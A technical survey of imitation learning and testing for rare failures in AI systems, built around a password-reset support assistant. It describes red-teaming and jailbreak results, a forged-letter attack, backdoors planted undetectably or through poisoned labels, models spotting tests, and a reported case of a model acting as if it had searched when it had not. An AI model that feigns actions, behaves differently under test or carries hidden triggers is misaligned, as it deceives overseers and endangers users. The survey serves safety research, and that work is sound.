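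In their 2024 experiments, Foster and colleagues used trained neural networks as demonstrators and gave each imitator the same network design as its demonstrator, so that realizability held. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated figure walks, and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of an episode from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged 1. For a given number of episodes, the imitator's shortfall in Walker2d did not grow with length. In BeamRider it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. The shortfall did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but longer sequences also needed a more complex policy. These results support the theorem in settings designed to satisfy realizability, its main assumption, which is not guaranteed to hold when the demonstrator is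 a person.

### Same openings, same customers

Unlike the average over ρ, the theorem covers contexts that the assistant's own replies bring about. But its guarantee is still an average over the mix of opening messages and the customers that P and Q share. These customers respond to a given chat in the same way whoever is conducting it.

An adversary can choose an opening that is rare in this mix. Because P and Q have the same mix of openings, the squared Hellinger distance between them is the average, over openings, of the squared distance between the chats that follow. As with single contexts, dividing this average by an opening's probability gives an upper bound on the squared distance for that opening. The bound is 0.184 for an opening that one customer in 1,000 uses, but for the forged letter, which is the first message in one chat in a million, it is again too large to guarantee anything.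 If no opening became more than ten times as likely among next year's customers, the average would grow at most tenfold, but a fraudster who always opens with the letter makes that opening a million times as likely.

A change in how customers respond has a similar effect. Suppose the worker and the assistant both ask whether the customer can see a green button. On the old login page every customer can, and the two continue identically. Then the company redesigns the page and every customer answers no. The worker would ask what they see instead, but the assistant has no record of a customer answering no, so it might do anything unless it recognises this and stops. The distance between P and Q is zero with the old page and may be one with the new page. A fraudster who adapts each message to the last reply also changes the environment, even if he opens with an ordinary greeting.

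Other ways of learning from demonstrations have the same restriction. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then finds a policy that earns a high reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for one version with linear rewards, the excess KL divergence between whole trajectories shrinks as 1/n. This divergence is also an average over the demonstrator's trajectories in one environment.

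The guarantee also makes the assistant resemble the worker as recorded, including her lapses. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to match the worker without her lapses. In their model, a random lapse replaces each of her actions with probability η. The number of demonstrations needed to learn the clean policy from records alone can grow like (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of actions per episode, even if the learner knows how the lapses arise. With lapses in 5% of actions and 100 actions per episode, that is a factor of roughly 170. If the learner can ask about the contexts it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially with T, even though the answers also contain lapses.

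### When actions are continuous

The trajectory guarantee works when the imitator can take exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time, as it can with words or buttons. A steering angle is a real number, so an imitator that is off by a thousandth of a degree has taken a different action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that from n examples a learner can estimate a smooth rule for choosing such actions to within about 1/n and still never match it exactly. The total variation distance between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's is then one, the maximum, so a bound in that distance is uninformative.

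The natural alternative is to measure the size of the error, but this can grow exponentially. Suppose a robot's deviation from its path, if uncorrected, becomes 1.2 times as large at each step and either stays on the same side or switches sides each time. Which one happens depends on the robot's mechanics, and the imitator can't learn this from the demonstrations because the demonstrator never deviates. If the imitator applies a correction of k times the deviation, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + k in the first case and by −1.2 + k in the second. For any k, at least one of these factors has a size of 1.2 or more, so a deviation of one millimetre can grow to nine metres in 50 steps.

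In this one-dimensional example, an imitator with a memory could see how its first correction turned out and adjust. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, for every method that learns only from demonstrations, even those with a memory, there are systems in which the error grows like 2ᵀ until it reaches a fixed ceiling. Even in systems that settle down if left alone, the error can grow like 1.05ᵀ, or 130-fold in 100 steps, if the imitator's policy is smooth, has no memory and adds only noise that doesn't depend on the state.

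These are worst cases, and the Walker2d imitators showed no such growth even though their actions were continuous. But developers may not be able to tell from the loss that they have a bad case. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained imitators on one of their hard systems, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while performance in operation got worse. Random actions did better than every trained policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task.

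Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator's corrections make disturbances die out. The second condition is the continuous counterpart of recoverability. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues get the necessary spread by adding small random disturbances to the demonstrator's actions, so that the records show how she corrects them. This supplies much of what DAgger collects, without repeated rounds of labelling.

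Zhang and colleagues also analyse action chunking, in which a robot plans several actions at once and carries them out without checking its state in between. They attribute its benefit to stability. If the system settles down by itself, a long enough chunk gives it time to do so before the imitator's next reaction can make things worse. A more common argument for chunking, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up.

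### When asking helps

If the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and shares its parameters across steps, the results of Foster and colleagues leave little general advantage to asking the demonstrator what to do in contexts the imitator reaches. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger advantage when the learner can't represent that policy. For example, a worker may choose among ten equally good greetings in a way that is hard to predict. An imitator that only needs to do as well as she does can learn a *value function* instead of predicting her choice. This function gives the expected total reward of taking each action and then letting the demonstrator act.

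Their algorithm, OVI, works through an episode one step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to the current step and asks the demonstrator what she would do there. It then finds the value function under which her actions beat the imitator's by the most, shifts the imitator towards actions with high value under that function, and repeats. The number of questions depends on how many value functions the learner considers, not on how complex the demonstrator's policy is. Methods that learn from demonstrations alone cannot match this in general. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions in which any such method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of possible states.

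They also tested OVI on four simulated control tasks, with demonstrator networks 64 units wide and imitators 2 to 64 units wide. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well at 64 units and worse as the imitator shrank, while OVI still did well at 2.

This efficiency comes with a weaker safety guarantee. In another of their experiments, OVI's reward approached the demonstrator's while the total variation distance between their trajectories did not change. A small distance would have limited even harms that nobody has listed, whereas matching the demonstrator's reward protects only against harms that lower the reward. If the reward doesn't include privacy, an assistant could resolve as many complaints as the worker and still disclose customers' addresses more often than she does.

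## Can testing find or rule out the bad contexts?

A company that can't tell from the training loss whether its assistant has bad contexts could run the assistant on many chats and have someone check the replies. Unlike the learning theorems, testing measures harm directly, works for any policy, and doesn't assume realizability. How much it can establish depends on how many chats the company tests and where it gets them.

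### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company draws n chats at random from those it expects, and the assistant does nothing harmful in any of them. If the assistant would do something harmful in a share s of all expected chats, the chance of this result is (1 − s)ⁿ. This is below 5% once s exceeds about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So the company can be 95% confident that s is below about 3/n. With 10,000 chats, that limit is about 3 in 10,000.

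Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion tests without a failure. A person who judged one chat a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 25,000 years to judge them all. If one test fails, showing the same limit takes about 4.7 billion tests in total. If the company then retrains the assistant to fix the failure, it has a new policy and must start counting again.

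Testing still takes less data than relying on the theorem of Foster and colleagues. The theorem needs about 370 billion demonstrations to guarantee, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in ten billion. About 46 billion tests with no failures would give the same guarantee.

Comparing the assistant with the worker is harder. Suppose again that she makes a certain disastrous mistake once in ten million chats. Showing that the assistant is no worse would take 30 million clean tests, but nobody would know to run that many, because nobody would know her rate. Even if all 50,000 chats of her career went well, we could conclude only that her rate is below about 1 in 17,000. A bound on the divergence avoids this problem because it limits the extra harm whatever her rate is.

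These limits apply only to the distribution the company sampled. The forged letter appears in one chat in a million, so a random test of 100,000 chats has a 90% chance of not including it. Even after 3 billion tests without a failure, the assistant might fail every time on a chat that makes up one in a billion of those sampled, and a fraudster can send that chat as often as he likes. For contexts that never occur in the sampled distribution, passing the test puts no limit on how often the assistant fails.

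### Replaying real conversations

Random testing needs realistic chats, and a company that already runs an older system has plenty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. OpenAI takes conversations between users and an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often the new model will show it after release. The method therefore estimates probabilities, with recent traffic as the reference distribution, and also produces examples that developers can study.

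OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates after release. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times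 as high.

The replayed conversations contain the older model's replies, so the new model sees slightly different contexts from those its own replies would produce. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the real service, rather than to this mismatch. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

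Replayed conversations also look like real use. When asked to identify tests from transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. A model that detects a test may behave differently, and the result is then a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company treats it as an addition to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

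### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* can estimate the probability of a rare failure with far fewer tests. The tester samples from a different distribution in which the failure is common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a tester suspects that forged letters fool the assistant and puts one in half of her test chats, although only one real chat in a million has one. She weights each failure on a letter by 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If the assistant fails on all 500 letters in 1,000 chats, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. But she had to suspect the letters first, and her estimate leaves out failures on any other message she never samples.

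Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether an algorithm can find the inputs that lead to a rare output by itself. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. The task was to estimate how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities, which they measured using 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

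Two versions of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Both used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the token more likely. Another method did worse than these but better than random sampling. It splits the model's internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and pairs each sample's first part with every sample's second part, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Its advantage is that it doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton illustrate why this could matter with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

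*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to models that almost always succeed at a task. It reports that models with accuracies above 99.9% still differ up to 2.4-fold in their estimated failure rates, a difference an ordinary test would easily miss.

Importance sampling also works for the replies to a single context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given question. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. In tests on five open models, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. About 500 samples were enough to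 estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

Such small probabilities are common. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. A test with one reply per context misses most of the questions that can get a harmful answer.

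A developer could use the method to estimate q(B|x), the imitator's chance of harm in one context. Nobody can measure p(B|x) in a comparable way, because the worker can't answer the same message 10,000 times as if it were new. The estimate also doesn't carry over to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to attack the target. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording.

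### Working from near misses

Some failures come in degrees, and mild cases can lead a tester to severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that OpenAI's simulation loses precision for rare events, and they propose searching in stages. Their main example is a model that writes far too much. They send it 1,000 random prompts, keep the tenth with the longest responses, and generate new prompts by making small random changes to those. They then keep the longest tenth again and repeat the process. Each stage covers a tenth of the probability of the one before, so they can estimate the probability of a very long response by multiplying these fractions.

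For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last stage, 33.5% of the responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. A random sample of that size would contain about one response that long on average, too few for a good estimate.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use near misses to forecast failures in samples much larger than the test set. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They find that ln[1/Q(n)] tends to fall as a power of n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this pattern for many distributions,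 but not all.

For example, suppose Q(100) is about one in nine million, so the logarithm is 16, and Q(1,000) is 0.034%, so it is 8. If every tenfold increase in n halves the logarithm, it will be 4 at n = 10,000 and 2 at n = 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 1.8% and 14%. A company that tested 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would probably have seen no failure, but it should expect about one of its next 100,000 queries to produce a failure at least 14% of the time.

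Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. In their main experiments, they had a model write queries meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They sent these to two Claude models and the models' base versions, then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, and 34% of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

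The forecast assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. Both methods also depend on near misses that get progressively closer to the failure, and the forged letter may have none. If the assistant refuses firmly in every other chat with a failed identity check, the ten highest probabilities in a test would come from quite different chats, and a curve through them would carry no information about the letter.

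### The choice of distribution

Every probability in these studies is relative to some distribution of inputs. Eshra and colleagues create theirs artificially, by drawing 200 random numbers and using another model's vocabulary to turn them into a 40-token prompt. When they changed which model supplied the vocabulary, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They state that their numbers are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

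| Method | What it gives | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | An upper limit on the failure rate, and any failures it finds | Whatever the tester samples from |
| Williams and colleagues | Failure rates and examples | Recent conversations with an older model |
| Wu and Hilton | A probability, with examples only from importance sampling | Eight kinds of random token string |
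| Angell and colleagues | The probability of a harmful reply, with examples | The model's possible replies to one fixed query |
| Eshra and colleagues | A probability and examples | Artificial prompts |
| Jones and colleagues | A forecast of the highest failure probability among many queries | Queries that a model writes from a fixed instruction |

Most of the models in these studies are not pure imitators, because their developers also trained them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The base models and Wu and Hilton's small models, which learned only to predict text, come closest. The 3/n limit and the weights in importance sampling are valid for any policy, including an imitator. The measured failure rates don't carry over, and the pattern behind the forecasts of Jones and colleagues would have to be checked again for imitators. These studies also count all failures, whereas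 a comparison with the demonstrator would count only those beyond her own.

### Training on the failures found

A company that finds a failure can retrain the system to remove it. At the support desk, testers could pose as fraudsters, and whenever the system reset a password for one of them, the worker would write the reply she would have given. The company would add these corrections to the records and retrain. This is a form of *adversarial training*. It resembles DAgger, except that an adversary picks the contexts.

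Adversarial training helps by changing the training distribution. If the forged letter appears in one in 1,000 training chats instead of one in a million, the e/p bound on the divergence after the letter is a thousand times tighter for the same average error. But this protects only against letters like the one the testers found, because a different trick is still as rare in the data as before.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt to reach very high reliability in this way. The system, built at Redwood Research, continued short pieces of fan fiction and was supposed to never introduce an injury. A language model proposed continuations, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote deceptive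 examples by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested which words to replace.

Adversarial training made failures harder to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On randomly drawn stories, however, the classifier missed 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, which is too few to tell whether it improved. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.26%, and three with up to 0.32%.

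Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later judged the first account of these results too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher wrote a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. It also pointed out that the classifier was too small to fit even the adversarial examples it trained on, and that contractors mostly supplied borderline cases. The project is therefore weak evidence about what adversarial training could achieve with better execution.

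Later work has made language models more robust without eliminating failures. In one experiment from *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), training on harmful responses found by standard sampling cut the success rate of attacks from 75% to 36% with one sampling method and 41% with another. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) notes that a model may refuse an elaborate attack and then comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. It attributes this both to training prompts that cover too little of what people might ask and to a search around each prompt that may miss the worst variation. Its remedy is to generate many new prompts with a second model and search for the worst case near each.

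Training against a wider range of attacks can make a model refuse harmless requests. According to *CHASE* (2026), earlier methods usually trained and tested on the same family of attacks, which makes them look better than they are. *CHASE* instead trains against an attacker that discovers its own rewordings. The resulting model resists other kinds of attack better, but it also refuses more than 70% of harmless prompts that contain figurative language. An imitator this cautious would no longer act as its demonstrator does. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) takes another approach and trains the model to correct an unsafe answer it has already begun.

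Searching for bad contexts is unreliable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that red-teaming regularly misses failures that appear after release, and cites a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. When a search finds nothing, the developers learn only that these testers found no failure with the tools and time they had. To put an upper limit on the remaining failures, the developers would need to know how likely the search was to find one, and they don't know this for attacks nobody has thought of.

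### Failures that no efficient test can find

Better testers would not remove the problem entirely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the firm can alter any such classifier so that no efficient tester who only submits inputs and sees the outputs can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Yet someone with a secret key can get the decision they want by changing almost any application very slightly.

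A system that decides whether to reset a password is also a classifier, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose an honest version copies the worker perfectly. The altered version would pass every test the honest one passes, including replayed conversations and any amount of efficient red-teaming. Its average divergence would be negligible, since otherwise random chats would soon reveal a difference. But in contexts made with the key, it would always reset the password even though the worker would refuse, so its worst-context divergence would be as large as possible.

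This also limits what anyone can certify. Even if a classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input never alter its decision, the altered version could fail near every input, and an efficient tester couldn't tell the two apart. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove this even for a tester who sees all the weights and the training data. They suggest defences that don't rely on detection, such as checking that the firm trained the model as agreed, including the random choices involved.

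The theorem concerns deliberate alteration and doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such hidden behaviour by accident. But it rules out a test that works for every model, so a developer who wants a guarantee in every context must rely on something about how the model was made.

### Learning a hidden condition from examples

How the alteration gets into the model matters a good deal. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies hidden conditions that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. For an imitator, the labels are the demonstrator's recorded actions. A corrupt worker might reset passwords whenever an accomplice greets her in a certain style, and an assistant trained on her chats would learn to do the same.

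Kaneko proves that such a condition can't be both easy to install and hard to learn, because a training procedure that installs it is also a way to learn it. If training on m labelled examples installs the condition, a defender with m examples, each marked as meeting the condition or not, can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises it about as accurately. If no efficient procedure can learn the condition, training can't install it.

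Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the condition depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when a secret made the condition cryptographically hard to learn.

Kaneko's result is consistent with that of Goldwasser and colleagues because the two assume different attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker tamper with the weights or with the random choices in training. Kaneko excludes both, along with training inputs that an attacker has optimised to carry the secret, and assumes that the attacker's and the defender's examples come from the same distribution. A company that collects its own records and runs its own training can plausibly meet these conditions,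 but one that buys a finished model usually can't check them.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the defender has the labelled examples. Kaneko leaves open where they would come from and notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply them. In practice they come from red-teaming or from investigating incidents. The company with the corrupt worker has her chats, but to label them it must know which resets were wrongful. If it had known that before training, it could have removed those chats. Methods that try to infer the condition from the model itself can supply some labels. In Kaneko's experiments these labels were good enough for moderately complex conditions, but more complex conditions required more examples.

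Nobody planted the failure on the forged letter, so the company has no attacker's data set to match. To find 100 examples of the letter in ordinary traffic, it would have to search about 100 million chats, and it would first have to know what to look for.

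## Which assumptions bound the error in every single context?

If nobody can find the forged letter by testing, a guarantee about it must rest on an assumption that connects it to contexts in the records. Statisticians have worked out what happens without such an assumption, mostly by studying *conformal prediction*, a method for putting a margin of error around any predictor's output.

### Why some assumption is needed

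*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using a range that is right 95% of the time. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, she fits a predictor to data from some past patients and measures the size of its errors on, say, 99 others. She uses the 95th smallest error as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If a new patient comes from the same population, the error for that patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. This holds for any population and any predictor, though a poor predictor makes the margin wider.

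A prediction range with 95% *marginal coverage* contains the true value for 95% of patients on average. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the population, the range could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. *Conditional coverage* requires a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given their age, symptoms and everything else the doctor knows. Similarly, a small average divergence doesn't guarantee a small divergence in the worst context.

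Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of Lei and Wasserman's result that methods with conditional coverage for every possible population give useless answers in almost all contexts that individually have probability zero. Contexts that include continuous measurements are of this kind. If such a method guarantees 95% coverage when predicting a number, its predicted range is infinitely long at least 95% of the time. If it predicts one of 20 labels, its predicted set includes each label at least 95% of the time, so the set contains at least 19 labels on average.

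This is because every context lies in a region so improbable that the records almost certainly contain nothing from it. In some possible population, a given label is correct throughout that region, so the method must include it there 95% of the time. The records from that population look the same as those from the real one, so the method must include the label for the real population too. The same argument applies to every other label.

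Imitation has a similar problem, although the theorem concerns sets of predictions and doesn't apply directly to policies. Two workers could behave identically except after the forged letter, when one always refuses to reset the password and the other always resets it. If the letter is missing from the records, both workers could leave the same records, and a given training method would then produce the same imitator. If this imitator refuses with probability q after the letter, its total variation distance is 1 − q from the worker who refuses and q from the worker who resets. At least one of these distances is 0.5 or more, whatever the training method.

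Vovk's theorem does not apply to contexts with a positive probability, because a method could rely solely on past cases of exactly the same context. Every possible chat might technically qualify, but most are far too rare for this to help. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) lists two other exceptions: knowing the true distribution, or postulating one, as Bayesian statisticians do.

### Guarantees for groups and for most contexts

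A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Any method with 99.5% marginal coverage meets it, because even if all its errors fall in one such group, that group's error rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. This is the same division as in the e/p bound. But 99.5% coverage requires very wide ranges. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

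The doctor can get useful ranges by considering only simple groups, such as age bands or all patients within some distance of a given one. Barber and colleagues measure the complexity of a collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups defined by distance in a space of ten measurements, the VC dimension is 11. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of records from the smallest group, their method produces ranges close to the best of their kind. A company could use this method to get separate guarantees for chats about refunds and chats about passwords, which amounts to a bound over a small family of deployment distributions. However, the forged letter could still work every time it is used in a chat about passwords.

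Another compromise is to guarantee a minimum coverage in most contexts. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality to conditional coverage. With 95% marginal coverage, at least 90% of contexts have coverage of 50% or more. The 50% figure rises if coverage varies little between contexts. In Colombo's tests on four data sets, the estimated variance was around 0.01, which would raise the figure to about 65% if the estimate were exact. Neither calculation guarantees any coverage for 99% of contexts.

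Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, put more weight on the worst contexts. Let m be the chance of a wrong prediction in a given context. Marginal coverage keeps the average of m below α. Lee and Ren instead aim to keep the average of mᵏ below αᵏ, which becomes a guarantee for practically every context as k grows. The share of contexts where m is at least ε is then at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 10% and ε = 20%, this bound is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

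m² is the chance that two independent predictions in the same context are both wrong, but ordinary records contain only one outcome per context. Lee and Ren therefore replace single contexts with randomly chosen neighbourhoods and use pairs of records, weighted by how strongly they belong to each neighbourhood. This gives an exact guarantee without assumptions about the distribution, but only for the average error within most neighbourhoods.

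### When every context is common

The simplest assumption that covers every context is that there are finitely many and none is rare. If each has a probability of at least p_min under ρ and the average divergence is e, the e/p bound gives, for every context x,

KL(x) ≤ e/p_min

Suppose customers choose from drop-down menus instead of writing freely. The menus allow 200 combinations, and each accounts for at least one chat in 1,000. If the divergence averages 0.00001 nats, it is at most 0.01 nats for every combination. When the worker always responds to a combination in the same way, the assistant errs at most 1% of the time, even if a fraudster picks the combination.

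If the worker always responds the same way to the same combination, one example of each combination is enough for the assistant to look up what she did. About 9,900 chats give a 99% chance that every combination appears at least once.

This assumption fails quickly as contexts become more detailed. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million combinations of answers, so the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million. Even if all combinations are equally likely, the same average divergence then guarantees only that the worst combination's divergence is at most about 10 nats. Free text allows so many more contexts that the bound is useless.

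### When behaviour changes gradually

A worker who approves a refund of $40 will probably approve one of $41. If the worker's policy and the imitator's policy both change gradually between similar contexts, good imitation in common contexts limits the error in rare contexts that are similar to them.

Suppose contexts are points in a d-dimensional space, and the imitator's and worker's policies each change by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) in total variation distance per unit of distance between contexts. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies in the worst context. At a distance r from that context, each policy has changed by at most Lr, so the gap between them has shrunk by at most 2Lr. The gap is therefore still at least D/2 within a radius of D/(4L).

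Now suppose every ball of radius r has a probability of at least c × rᵈ under ρ, so that training leaves no holes. The ball around the worst context then has a probability of at least c(D/4L)ᵈ. Since the gap in it is at least D/2, the average distance a satisfies

a ≥ (D/2) × c × (D/4L)ᵈ

and solving for D gives

D ≤ (2(4L)ᵈa/c)^(1/(d+1))

Suppose refund requests differ only in their amount, measured as a fraction of the largest possible amount, so d = 1. Let L = c = 1, so changing the amount by 1% of the full range changes the chance of approval by at most one percentage point. If the average distance is 0.0001, the worst distance is at most 0.03, even for an amount that a fraudster picks. The bound weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions increases.

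| Dimensions (d) | Largest possible distance in any context, for a = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | No limit, since the formula gives 1.6 |

Lowering the limit to 0.1 in ten dimensions would require an average distance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. A better proof could improve only the constants. An imitator can differ from the worker around just one context, with the difference fading farther from that context. As the largest difference shrinks, the average distance then shrinks at the same rate as in the bound.

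Smoothness also limits the error in each individual context. If the two policies differ by τ in some training context, then in a context at distance h from it they differ by at most τ + 2Lh. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) develops error bounds of this kind for controllers, which grow with distance from the data. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) points out two practical obstacles. Developers rarely know the Lipschitz constants of a trained network, and beyond a few dimensions, checking that every point has a sample nearby takes a lot of computation. In a unit cube, with distance measured along the coordinate that differs most, placing a sample within 0.05 of every point takes ten samples in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions.

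### When the policy is linear

Assuming a simple formula for the worker's behaviour can extend a guarantee much further. Suppose she pays a customer one fixed credit for each hour of downtime and another for each lost file. The imitator uses the same formula but has to learn the two amounts.

Let x be the list of features, here hours and files, and v the list of errors in the learned amounts. The error in a context is v·x. Write Σ for the average of xxᵀ over the training distribution, so that the average squared error is vᵀΣv. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

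(v·x)² ≤ (xᵀΣ⁻¹x) × (vᵀΣv)

The first factor on the right is the context's *leverage score*, which is high if the context relies on features that are rare in training. The squared error in any context is at most its leverage score times the average squared error.

In the training records, 999 of every 1,000 such chats concern one hour of downtime, and the other concerns one lost file. Σ then has 0.999 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The leverage is about 1 for an hour of downtime and 1,000 for a lost file. If the average squared error is 0.01 squared dollars, the credit is off by at most about 10 cents for downtime but by as much as $3.16 for a lost file.

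A customer who suffered both downtime and a lost file has a leverage of 1,001, which again allows an error of $3.16. No training chat combined the two, so the minimum-probability bound would not cover this customer. But a customer who claims ten lost files, as a fraudster would, has a leverage of 100,000, and the error could reach $31.62. The company could protect itself by collecting as many chats about lost files as about downtime, which would reduce the leverage of one lost file from 1,000 to 2. If lost files never appeared in training, there would be no finite leverage and therefore no bound.

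### Do trained networks and people fit these conditions?

Neural networks are far more flexible than a linear formula. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) study networks built from the ReLU function, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. The function to be learned is itself such a network, of a known size, so realizability holds. The learner can even choose the inputs and see the function's exact values there.

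The number of samples needed to learn a neural network with a small error at every input provably grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the network's depth. With 15 input variables, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights bounded by 2, an error below 1/1,024 everywhere takes more samples than there are atoms in the universe, by the usual estimate. The number needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables. The two numbers differ because these networks can represent a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. Some such spike always fits between the samples, where the learner cannot detect it.

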